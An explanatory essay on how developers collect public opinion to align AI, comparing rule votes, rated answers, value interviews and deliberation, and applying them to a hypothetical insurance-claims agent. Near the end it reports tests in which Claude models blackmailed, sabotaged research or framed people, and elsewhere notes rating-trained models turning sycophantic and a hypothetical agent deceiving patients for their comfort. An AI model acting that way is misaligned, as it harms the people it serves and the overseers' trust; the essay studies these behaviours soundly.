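A company that wants its chatbot to reflect public opinion has to collect that opinion in a form it can use for training. Researchers call this value elicitation, and the form depends on the training method. Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic developed, needs general statements, because developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A model compares possible answers against these principles, and training makes it more likely to give the answers that fit them better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs judgements of particular answers, because people compare or rate the answers themselves and training favours the kinds they prefer.

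Projects that collect public preferences for training AI also differ in whether they ask about general principles or specific cases. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had Americans vote on general rules for a chatbot. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people what mattered to them in general and then had them rate chatbot answers. Participants in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) were asked only to judge answers. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, started from difficult cases and derived general values from them.

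| Project | Who took part | What they judged | How the researchers combined the answers | What they did with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Short rules for a chatbot | Kept the rules with most support across opinion groups | Trained a model on them |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people from 75 countries | General qualities, then answers from 21 models | Left them separate, linked to each person's profile | Published them for research and training |
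| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Looked for patterns of disagreement with OpenAI's own rules | Changed some of the rules |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 US adults | What matters in one of three cases, and which values are wiser | Built a network of values and ranked them | Had not yet trained a model on it |

### Voting on rules

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the vote on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The sample matched US adults on age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements such as "AI should be respectful". After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275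 statements remained.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

If 86% of each group agree with a statement, its score is 0.74. If everyone in one group agrees but only 72% of the other do, the average of the two groups is still 86%, but the score falls to 0.72. The cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement would have entered the constitution and the second would not. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models.

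*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two shares protects the smaller group, but not a minority spread across both groups. A rule that would harm 5% of people could still score about 0.90 if only they voted against it.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended, more than Anthropic's, to describe good behaviour rather than rule out bad behaviour.

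The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models are from 2023 and long outdated, but comparing them is still informative. Elo scores, which come from chess, turn wins in head-to-head comparisons into points.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
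| Helpfulness (Elo, ±9) | 6 | 8 |
| Harm (Elo, ±9) | 0 | 22 |

The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large difference on disability. On harm, the difference was small and only just statistically significant: 22 Elo points, which means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model did better, because the paper calls the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

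Some differences in behaviour matched the differences between the constitutions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model refused to answer. But they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this. Similar test scores could therefore mean that the two constitutions require similar behaviour, or that the choice of principles has little influence on these tests.

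### What people say they value and what they rate highly

The PRISM project collected its data in November and December 2023. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important certain qualities were in an AI language model. They then held about six conversations each, roughly 60% of them on subjects they considered controversial or important to their values. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Afterwards they rated the best answer on the same qualities and said how much each had influenced their choice.

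The averages below come from a reanalysis of 1,396 of the participants by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*.

| Quality | Importance in general | Importance in choosing the best answer | Performance of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Well written | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
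| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| Summarises several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creative | 69.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

On average, participants' general priorities were fairly similar to the ones they gave when explaining their choices. Helpfulness, accuracy and good writing came first both times. The main difference was in how much participants cared whether an answer reflected their own values. They rated this the least important quality in general, but more important than creativity or a range of viewpoints when they explained their choices. Part of this rise may come from the topics, and from people skipping the question when values were irrelevant to the conversation.

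Individual answers matched less well. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities a person called important in the survey and the reasons the same person later gave for their choices. They suggest that people may find it hard to state preferences in general, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. A person may also care about safety but never have a conversation in which it matters. The high safety ratings in the table support this last explanation, because people can't use safety to choose between answers that are all safe. Nearly everyone also called accuracy important, and correlations are hard to find when people's ratings differ so little.

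The reasons people give for their choices may also be wrong, so Chen and colleagues analyzed the ratings themselves. They compared each of 29,347 answers with other answers to the same message, accounting for which model wrote it and where it appeared on the screen. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with scores 2.1 points lower. Cautious phrases made practically no difference.

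People may still have valued facts and safety, as they said they did. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual, so a preference for length may partly be a preference for information. Cautious phrases had almost no relation to how safe an answer seemed, so they are a poor measure of safety.

The link between stated priorities and ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When they used features of the text, such as numbers and names as a sign of factual content, people who gave a quality higher priority did not detectably give higher ratings to answers with more of it. A link did appear when the researchers used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. For example, people who cared relatively more about creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. The average effect was about 0.9 points for a one-standard-deviation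 difference in both the priority and the model's reputation.

One possible explanation, from construal-level theory, is that people may state their priorities in abstract terms that match their overall impressions but reveal little about concrete features such as length. The results fit this explanation, but bad text measures could have produced much the same results. Specific feedback was more revealing than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length when they rated later ones.

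Information about a person improved predictions of what they would choose by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11 points.

### The same people two years later

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025. In 2023, these people had written a few sentences describing how an AI should always behave. When they saw their text again, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share using AI every day had risen from 5% to 32%.

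This is evidence against the idea that they had made up their answers on the spot, although it is easier to agree with one's own words than to produce them again. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats the same texts more cautiously, as "top of mind" preferences, because they average only about 40 words.

The returning participants also compared four versions of a small language model without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one version on everyone's PRISM ratings and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual. A third had no PRISM training, and a fourth received a written description of the user. Participants rated the individually adjusted version's first answer best in 31.8% of comparisons, compared with 28.5% for the version trained on everyone's ratings, 22.0% for the one without PRISM training and 17.7% for the one given a description.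 The version given a description did worst largely because its answers were shorter.

Training on ratings had the side effect of making both versions more sycophantic (too quick to flatter and agree with the user) and more like a friend than a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to both traits, even after the researchers accounted for response length. Yet some people in the original survey had asked for an AI that would challenge their views. The researchers did not report whether those people later rewarded flattery, but a developer who used only their ratings would not learn of that request.

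### Comparing people's choices with a company's rules

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Participants in the company's 2025 project ranked answers to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree and explained their rankings, but did not review the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If that figure is based on choices between two answers, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

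The 80% figure depends on how the reasoning model interpreted the Model Spec, which can be read in different ways. The model had also been trained partly on human preference data, so it may have chosen popular answers even where the Model Spec did not favour them. That would make the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI system suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI system checked them against the reasons people had given. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. It never asked the participants whether they agreed with the rules it had inferred from their choices.

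Asking participants about rules would have been useful, because a person can like an answer without wanting a rule that produces more of the same. OpenAI gives the example of political persuasion. Someone judging a single persuasive message may see nothing wrong with it, but a rule that allowed such messages could permit manipulation on a large scale. OpenAI's earlier pilot studies, with around 1,000 people, had covered proposed rules as well as model behaviour. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the feedback methods the company is investing in.

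Other projects ask people only for their personal preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to rank answers by their own preferences and to ignore what the company or other people might value. Participants in the Polis vote were asked what an AI should do for everyone, so differences between the two kinds of data may come from this difference in the question rather than from how concrete the question was.

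### Drawing values out of cases

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman wanted values specific enough to guide an answer but general enough to apply to more than one. Participants chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.

An interviewer based on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, asked participants what they would pay attention to when answering. If a participant replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about their own experience or about the good the slogan was meant to protect. Each interview was supposed to end with a "values card", which gave the value a title and listed what someone who holds it looks for. About 97% of participants reached that stage.

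GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

They ranked the values with PageRank, a method first developed for web pages. A value's score rises with each arrow that points to it, and rises more if the arrow comes from a high-ranking value. So if people consider A wiser than B and D wiser than A, D gets some credit from both votes. In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy", the value that women with relevant experience mentioned most often, rose in this ranking as more votes came in but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

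When the researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. Participants also rated the process more favourably than separate samples rated two Polis votes run for comparison. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling. Researchers could measure how much by testing stories with the two values swapped. People who agree that a chatbot should respect the girl's informed autonomy may still disagree about what it should say to her.

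Another way to get from cases to principles is to ask people why they preferred an answer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasons from the HelpSteer2 dataset with the general principles people had written for PRISM.

| Theme | Reasons for preferring an answer | General principles |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
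| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Safety and fairness may be rare among the reasons because most answers in the dataset raised neither issue. The wording of the questions also matters, since PRISM asked people to describe an AI's "personality traits" and the content they did not want to see, which invites comments on tone and safety. The two datasets came from different people, so the table does not show that anyone changed their mind.

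The researchers used an AI system to write one constitution from both sources and another from the preferences in HelpSteer2 alone. Of 51 people who compared the two, 41 preferred the combined version for themselves, and 40 preferred it as a set of rules for AI in the United States. Everyone who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness chose the combined version. Small models trained on the two constitutions scored similarly on standard tests. On 100 provocative prompts, the model trained on the combined constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model.

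Some researchers would rather keep the judged cases, much as courts keep precedents, than reduce them to principles. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes collecting questions that people might ask an AI in a particular field and holding workshops where experts identify which features of those questions matter. A language model would then generate variations, and the public would judge and improve them. By contrast, *CALMA* (2025) describes a method called STELA, in which community groups judge sample dialogues chosen by researchers, who then derive written rules from the judgements.

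### How often people reverse their own choices

People's judgments of cases are a good guide only if they would judge the same case the same way again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly among dozens of others, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled.

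The second of two studies had 82 participants. Three of its pairs were meant to be easy and three to be controversial. The last column gives the share of answers that differed from the choice the same person made more often.

| Pair of patients | Chose the more popular patient | Departed from own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 0.6% |
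| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 14.2% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 13.6% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 12.1% |

People choosing at random 20 times would depart from their own usual choice about 41% of the time, so most participants clearly had preferences even in the controversial cases. But the 14% figure understates the risk of asking only once. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, independently each time, will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time.

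Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar results among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair of patients, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. People were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the details conflicted. About two thirds of those who had passed the attention checks dropped out before the third session. If those who stayed were more careful than average, a typical survey would find more inconsistent answers.

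Some reversals probably come from carelessness, but others may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer details over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. As they explained their reasons, some people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether a detail such as having dependents should count. A developer might want to train on the later answer if the person had reconsidered, but not if they were merely tired, and the developer can't tell from the choices alone which happened.

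How much unstable answers matter depends on whether the developer wants to predict individual choices or estimate a population average. Models that predicted individual choices made more errors for people whose answers were unstable. Random reversals in opposite directions would largely cancel out in a population average, but neither kidney study measured whether the averages stayed the same.

### Whether agreement on principles survives in particular cases

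People in these projects agreed more about rules than about which answers they preferred. In the Polis vote, the median statement was about as divisive as one that splits voters 87.5% to 12.5%. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model would give a person's favourite answer only 45% of the time when shown with three other models chosen at random. The two figures measure different things, because someone who votes against a rule rejects it, while someone who prefers another model's answer may still find the popular model's answer perfectly acceptable.

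Some of the agreement on rules also reveals little about people's preferences. One rule in the public constitution is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which hardly anyone could oppose. Bell and colleagues found that single principles are a weak test of opinion even when they are more specific. When 50 people rated principles one at a time, those from each constitution averaged above 4 out of 5 for personal agreement, with no significant difference between the two. Clear preferences appeared only when a different group compared the complete lists.

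The kidney studies suggest that disagreement comes from competing serious claims rather than from concrete detail. In the easy pairs, which were as concrete as the controversial ones, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient. Disagreement and reversals appeared when each patient had a serious claim. The researchers had picked the pairs for this contrast, so the results show that a concrete case can be almost unanimous, but not how common hard cases are. OpenAI's results fit the same explanation. Participants largely agreed with its rules on honesty and fairness, and disagreed mostly about subjects such as political and sexual content, where freedom of expression can conflict with preventing harm.

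This resembles the competing-values explanation of why white Americans accept racial equality as an ideal but reject measures to achieve it. On that explanation, agreement would hold in cases where only one principle applies and weaken where two conflict. None of these projects tested this directly, because none had the same people vote on principles and then judge cases chosen to make those principles conflict. PRISM came closest, but its participants chose their own topics.

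A public constitution also gives a model the least guidance when its rules conflict. The constitution from the Polis vote requires the model to be as friendly as possible and as objective as possible, but doesn't specify what to do when a user asks for an opinion of a bad business plan. Participants voted on each rule separately, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

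## Choosing a measure for a given alignment decision

A developer might build an AI agent that compares each health insurance claim with the patient's records and policy, then pays it, refuses it or passes it to a member of staff. More thorough checks would catch more invalid claims but make sick people wait longer, and a list of separately approved rules does not settle that conflict. To decide when the agent should pay, refuse or pass on a claim, the developer could consult the public through general questions, use-specific questions, judged cases or deliberation.

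### What the developer would learn

General questions cost the least to ask, and a pollster can repeat one every year. The answers may reflect lasting views, since most people in PRISM-X still agreed with what they had written about AI two years earlier. People would probably rank accuracy and fairness near the top if asked which values an AI system should have.

People can agree that an AI system should be fair but mean different things by it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites an analysis of 84 ethical codes for AI, which found that the codes converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but that their interpretations of these principles differed substantially. One person may consider an AI claims agent fair if its error rate is equally low for every ethnic group. Another may also want it to give the benefit of the doubt to patients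 who could not pay for treatment themselves. Both would choose "fairness" in a survey, even though they want different systems.

A use-specific question at least names the task. Only 23% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims, which would be a good reason for an insurer to hesitate. But the question did not mention whether the tool could refuse a claim or whether a patient could appeal. Some of those who were uncomfortable might accept a tool that could only approve claims. A developer could ask about several versions, but would then have to choose which ones to list and how to describe them.

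Asking people to judge cases can show how they weigh one kind of mistake against another. In this invented example, the agent handles 1,000 claims of similar size, 100 of which are invalid.

| Setting | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Lenient | 5 | 40 | 45 |

Someone who chooses the lenient setting accepts 30 more invalid payments to prevent 13 wrongful refusals. That person must consider a wrongful refusal at least 2.3 times as bad as an invalid payment. The developer could narrow this figure by varying the numbers. A general question would have suggested the opposite preference, because someone who says that accuracy matters most appears to want the strict setting, which makes fewer mistakes.

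The weakness of judged cases is that several rules can fit the same answers. If people want the agent to pay whenever a doctor's letter supports the claim, they may trust doctors, or they may sympathise with anyone ill enough to need a letter. The two explanations predict the same answers in ordinary cases, but different ones when the letter comes from a clinic under investigation for fraud. Gabriel describes the same difficulty for AI systems that infer people's goals from their behaviour. He adds that everyday choices reveal little about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies.

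Deliberation would give people time to learn how claims work. They might find out that staff already refuse some valid claims, or that invalid payments raise everyone's premiums. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* argues that better question formats are unlikely to be enough when people don't know about a trade-off. It cites research in which making a model warmer also made it less accurate, which would matter for an agent that has to break bad news. But the paper also says that some divisions are moral, so more information may not end them. Deliberation also involves few people, and an insurer that organised it could keep awkward questions off the agenda.

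The four measures could easily lead to different decisions. Apart from Quinnipiac's 23%, the results below are invented.

| Measure | Result | What the developer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| General question | Accuracy is the most important quality | Use the strict setting |
| Use-specific question | 23% are comfortable | Do not launch the agent |
| Judged cases | Most people prefer fewer wrongful refusals | Use the lenient setting |
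| Deliberation | Most participants accept an agent that can pay claims but not refuse them | Launch it with limited powers |

More data would not remove this conflict. The developer first has to decide whether the agent should follow the preferences people initially state, the preferences they would hold after reflection, or norms they could agree on.

### First answers, considered preferences and agreed norms

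Following people's first answers avoids having to decide which of their wishes to overrule. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may, for a person's long-term good, resist what they say they want. It also asks who could properly define that good: individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions. A developer who ignores stated preferences needs an answer to both questions.

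However, Gabriel gives three good reasons not to rely on preferences alone: people sometimes want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and they adapt to bad circumstances. He is writing about preferences revealed by behaviour, but the objections apply to survey answers too. Healthy customers might want the agent to refuse treatment to smokers. Patients whose insurers have always treated them badly might be satisfied with very little.

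Preferences after reflection avoid some of these problems. Gabriel defines them as what a person would want if they were rational and informed. Someone who greatly overestimates insurance fraud, for instance, might prefer the lenient setting after learning the true figure. But a well-informed person can still want to punish smokers. Reflection also doesn't settle which of a person's preferences should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences at different levels of abstraction and that it is unclear which level should take priority. The developer faces this problem when the same people value accuracy in general but choose the less accurate setting.

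Gabriel concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and he discusses three ways to find them. The first is to look for principles that people already widely support for different reasons, as they do human rights. The second is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. A person choosing rules for the claims agent this way would not know whether they were a healthy customer who wanted low premiums or a patient who needed expensive treatment, so they would have a reason to take wrongful refusals seriously. The third is to combine people's views through voting and discussion.

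Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that all its stakeholders have negotiated. They treat preferences as evidence of what people value, not as the target of alignment. On this view, the claims agent should meet the standards of a good claims assessor, whether or not the average customer likes the results.

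Their argument also affects how the developer should combine people's answers. A stricter agent might save 950 of an insurer's 1,000 customers $20 a year each, but cost the other 50, who are chronically ill, $300 each in wrongful refusals. If customers voted according to their own finances, the agent would win by 950 to 50. Adding up gains and losses would also favor it, since the savings total $19,000 and the losses $15,000. If each of the 50 lost $600 instead, the losses would total $30,000 and exceed the savings, but the vote would stay the same.

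Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to prioritize the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. For example, they consider letting copyright holders veto AI that copies their work, even if most users would enjoy the result. A similar veto would let the 50 patients block the stricter agent in both versions of the patient example. The counting method can therefore matter as much as the choice of survey.

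One objection is that people may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms people would hypothetically accept, and that each side can use its own system where disagreement does little harm to others. Separate systems do not help a patient, because the insurer chooses the agent and the patient suffers from its mistakes. Using hypothetical norms requires someone to guess how a negotiation would have ended. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) defends approximating agreement in this way when time and resources are limited, and cites evidence that people do the same when their decisions affect others.

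In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise the separate problem that people with bad values can agree on bad norms. Where bribery is normal, insurers and customers might all accept an AI agent that speeds up claims in return for payment. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and use people's preferences only to decide what those limits leave open. They point out that people say they want honesty but tend to reward answers that agree with them, much as participants in PRISM-X rewarded flattery.

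Fixed limits would also protect patients from well-meant deception. An agent judged only by patients' well-being might learn to tell them that an appeal was hopeless, to spare them months of stress. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this no matter how much good it did. But they defend their limits partly on the grounds that people want them on reflection, so their proposal still depends on evidence about considered preferences. It also doesn't help the developer choose between the strict and lenient settings, since an agent could be honest and lawful with either.

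Agreed norms matter most when people cannot avoid the system. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks whether subjecting people to an AI system's norms is coercive if they don't share those norms. One of its examples is a chatbot that refuses to add gendered language to an email. The paper does not claim to have shown that any actual case is coercive, and a user could write that email without help. The worry is more serious for an AI agent that decides insurance claims, because patients cannot approve their own claims. People's first answers to a survey may be good enough for setting a chatbot's tone, which each user can change, but they are a poor basis for deciding whose treatment an insurer pays for.

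### Training on values and training on cases

The developer also has to consider how well a model can learn from each kind of data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on different kinds of examples.

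| Training data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those dilemmas | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The conversations in the last row were quite unlike the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet training on them achieved the same result as training on the larger set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on these conversations also did better in a broader check of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

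The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial. To produce the advice, Claude wrote an answer and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues' impression is that principles and demonstrations work best together.

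This suggests that a developer should collect people's reasons as well as their verdicts. A thousand answers of "pay" or "refuse" might teach the claims agent to handle similar claims but not unfamiliar ones. The evidence does not show that general survey questions are better than judged cases, because the most successful training data also consisted of cases. It is also limited for this purpose because Claude wrote the reasons, Anthropic chose the values, and the tests were about blackmail and sabotage. Reasons from the public would be shorter and less consistent, and might teach a model less.

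Both Anthropic and OpenAI now rely more on explained values than on detailed rules. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values so that models can use judgement in cases their instructions do not cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update also dropped most of the rules on style, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

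Even when a developer explains the values a model should follow, it still needs to give difficult examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version of the spec similar to the old one and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Public judgements could help, provided the developer asks about cases in which the values conflict.

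### A combined design for the claims agent

The developer could start with principles, test them on randomised cases, and use deliberation only where the principles and the case results conflict. Some matters should be settled before anyone votes, including the insurer's legal duties and a ban on giving patients false reasons for a refusal.

In the first stage, a probability sample of policyholders would compare complete lists of principles, because almost everyone would approve of each principle on its own. One list might put quick payment first, another low premiums, and a third a human decision on every claim. Respondents would also explain their choice.

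In the second stage, the same people would each judge about a dozen claims. The researchers would randomly vary the cost of treatment, the seriousness of the illness, whether documents are missing, the chance that the policy excludes the claim, and how long staff would take to review it. Respondents would say whether the agent should pay the claim, refuse it or pass it to staff, and why. A small random group should judge the claims before seeing the principles, because people who have just endorsed a principle may stick to it to seem consistent.

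The researchers would then look for claims on which most people contradicted the principle they had chosen. Random reversals alone could not produce such a majority, because they were too rare in the kidney experiments.

For example, most people might want a human to decide every claim, but also want the agent to pay an obviously valid claim immediately when staff would take nine days. They might want the agent to treat similar claims alike, but also to make an exception for a patient who missed a deadline while in intensive care. These conflicts would go to the third stage, along with a few claims on which principles and judgements agreed, in case both were based on the same misconception.

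The third stage would be a deliberative poll with a control group. An independent body should choose the claims and write the briefing, even if the insurer pays. If 5% of customers were chronically ill, a random sample of 300 policyholders would include only about 15 of them, so the organisers should recruit more and report their views separately. The organisers could also give chronically ill participants a veto over rules that would make wrongful refusals more common.

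Participants might decide to change the principle, for instance by letting the agent pay claims on its own but requiring a human to approve every refusal. They might instead decide that their first reaction to a claim was wrong. If they remained divided, the agent could pass such claims to staff rather than being trained on an average that hides the disagreement. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and fixed.

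The developer would then train the agent on the final principles, the reasons for them and most of the judged claims, and use the remaining claims to test whether the agent could apply the principles to new cases. If it failed, the developer would know that the problem lay at least partly in the training, and that another opinion poll might not solve it.

Few decisions warrant all three stages. A company that sets values for a general model cannot list every use in advance, while the developer of a claims agent knows the task but has to set its limits, so the two may need separate norms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, covers the company's general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Public services also need legitimacy, because people often cannot go elsewhere. Gabriel argues that democratic processes can make decisions about AI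 legitimate, and that systems operating on a national scale may need democratic approval.

| Decision | Main measure | What to add | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad values for a general model | General questions that compare complete lists of principles | Judged cases in which the principles conflict, with people's reasons | The values must cover uses that nobody has listed, but hard cases make their meaning clear |
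| Limits on a product, such as what a claims agent may do without staff | Use-specific questions and randomised cases | Deliberation where principles and judgements disagree, with priority for the people most affected | The task is known, and its limits depend on trade-offs |
| Rules for a public service, such as AI in state health insurance | Deliberation that includes the people who depend on the service | A survey of the wider public and approval by an elected body | People cannot easily avoid the service, so its rules need public consent as well as good reasons |
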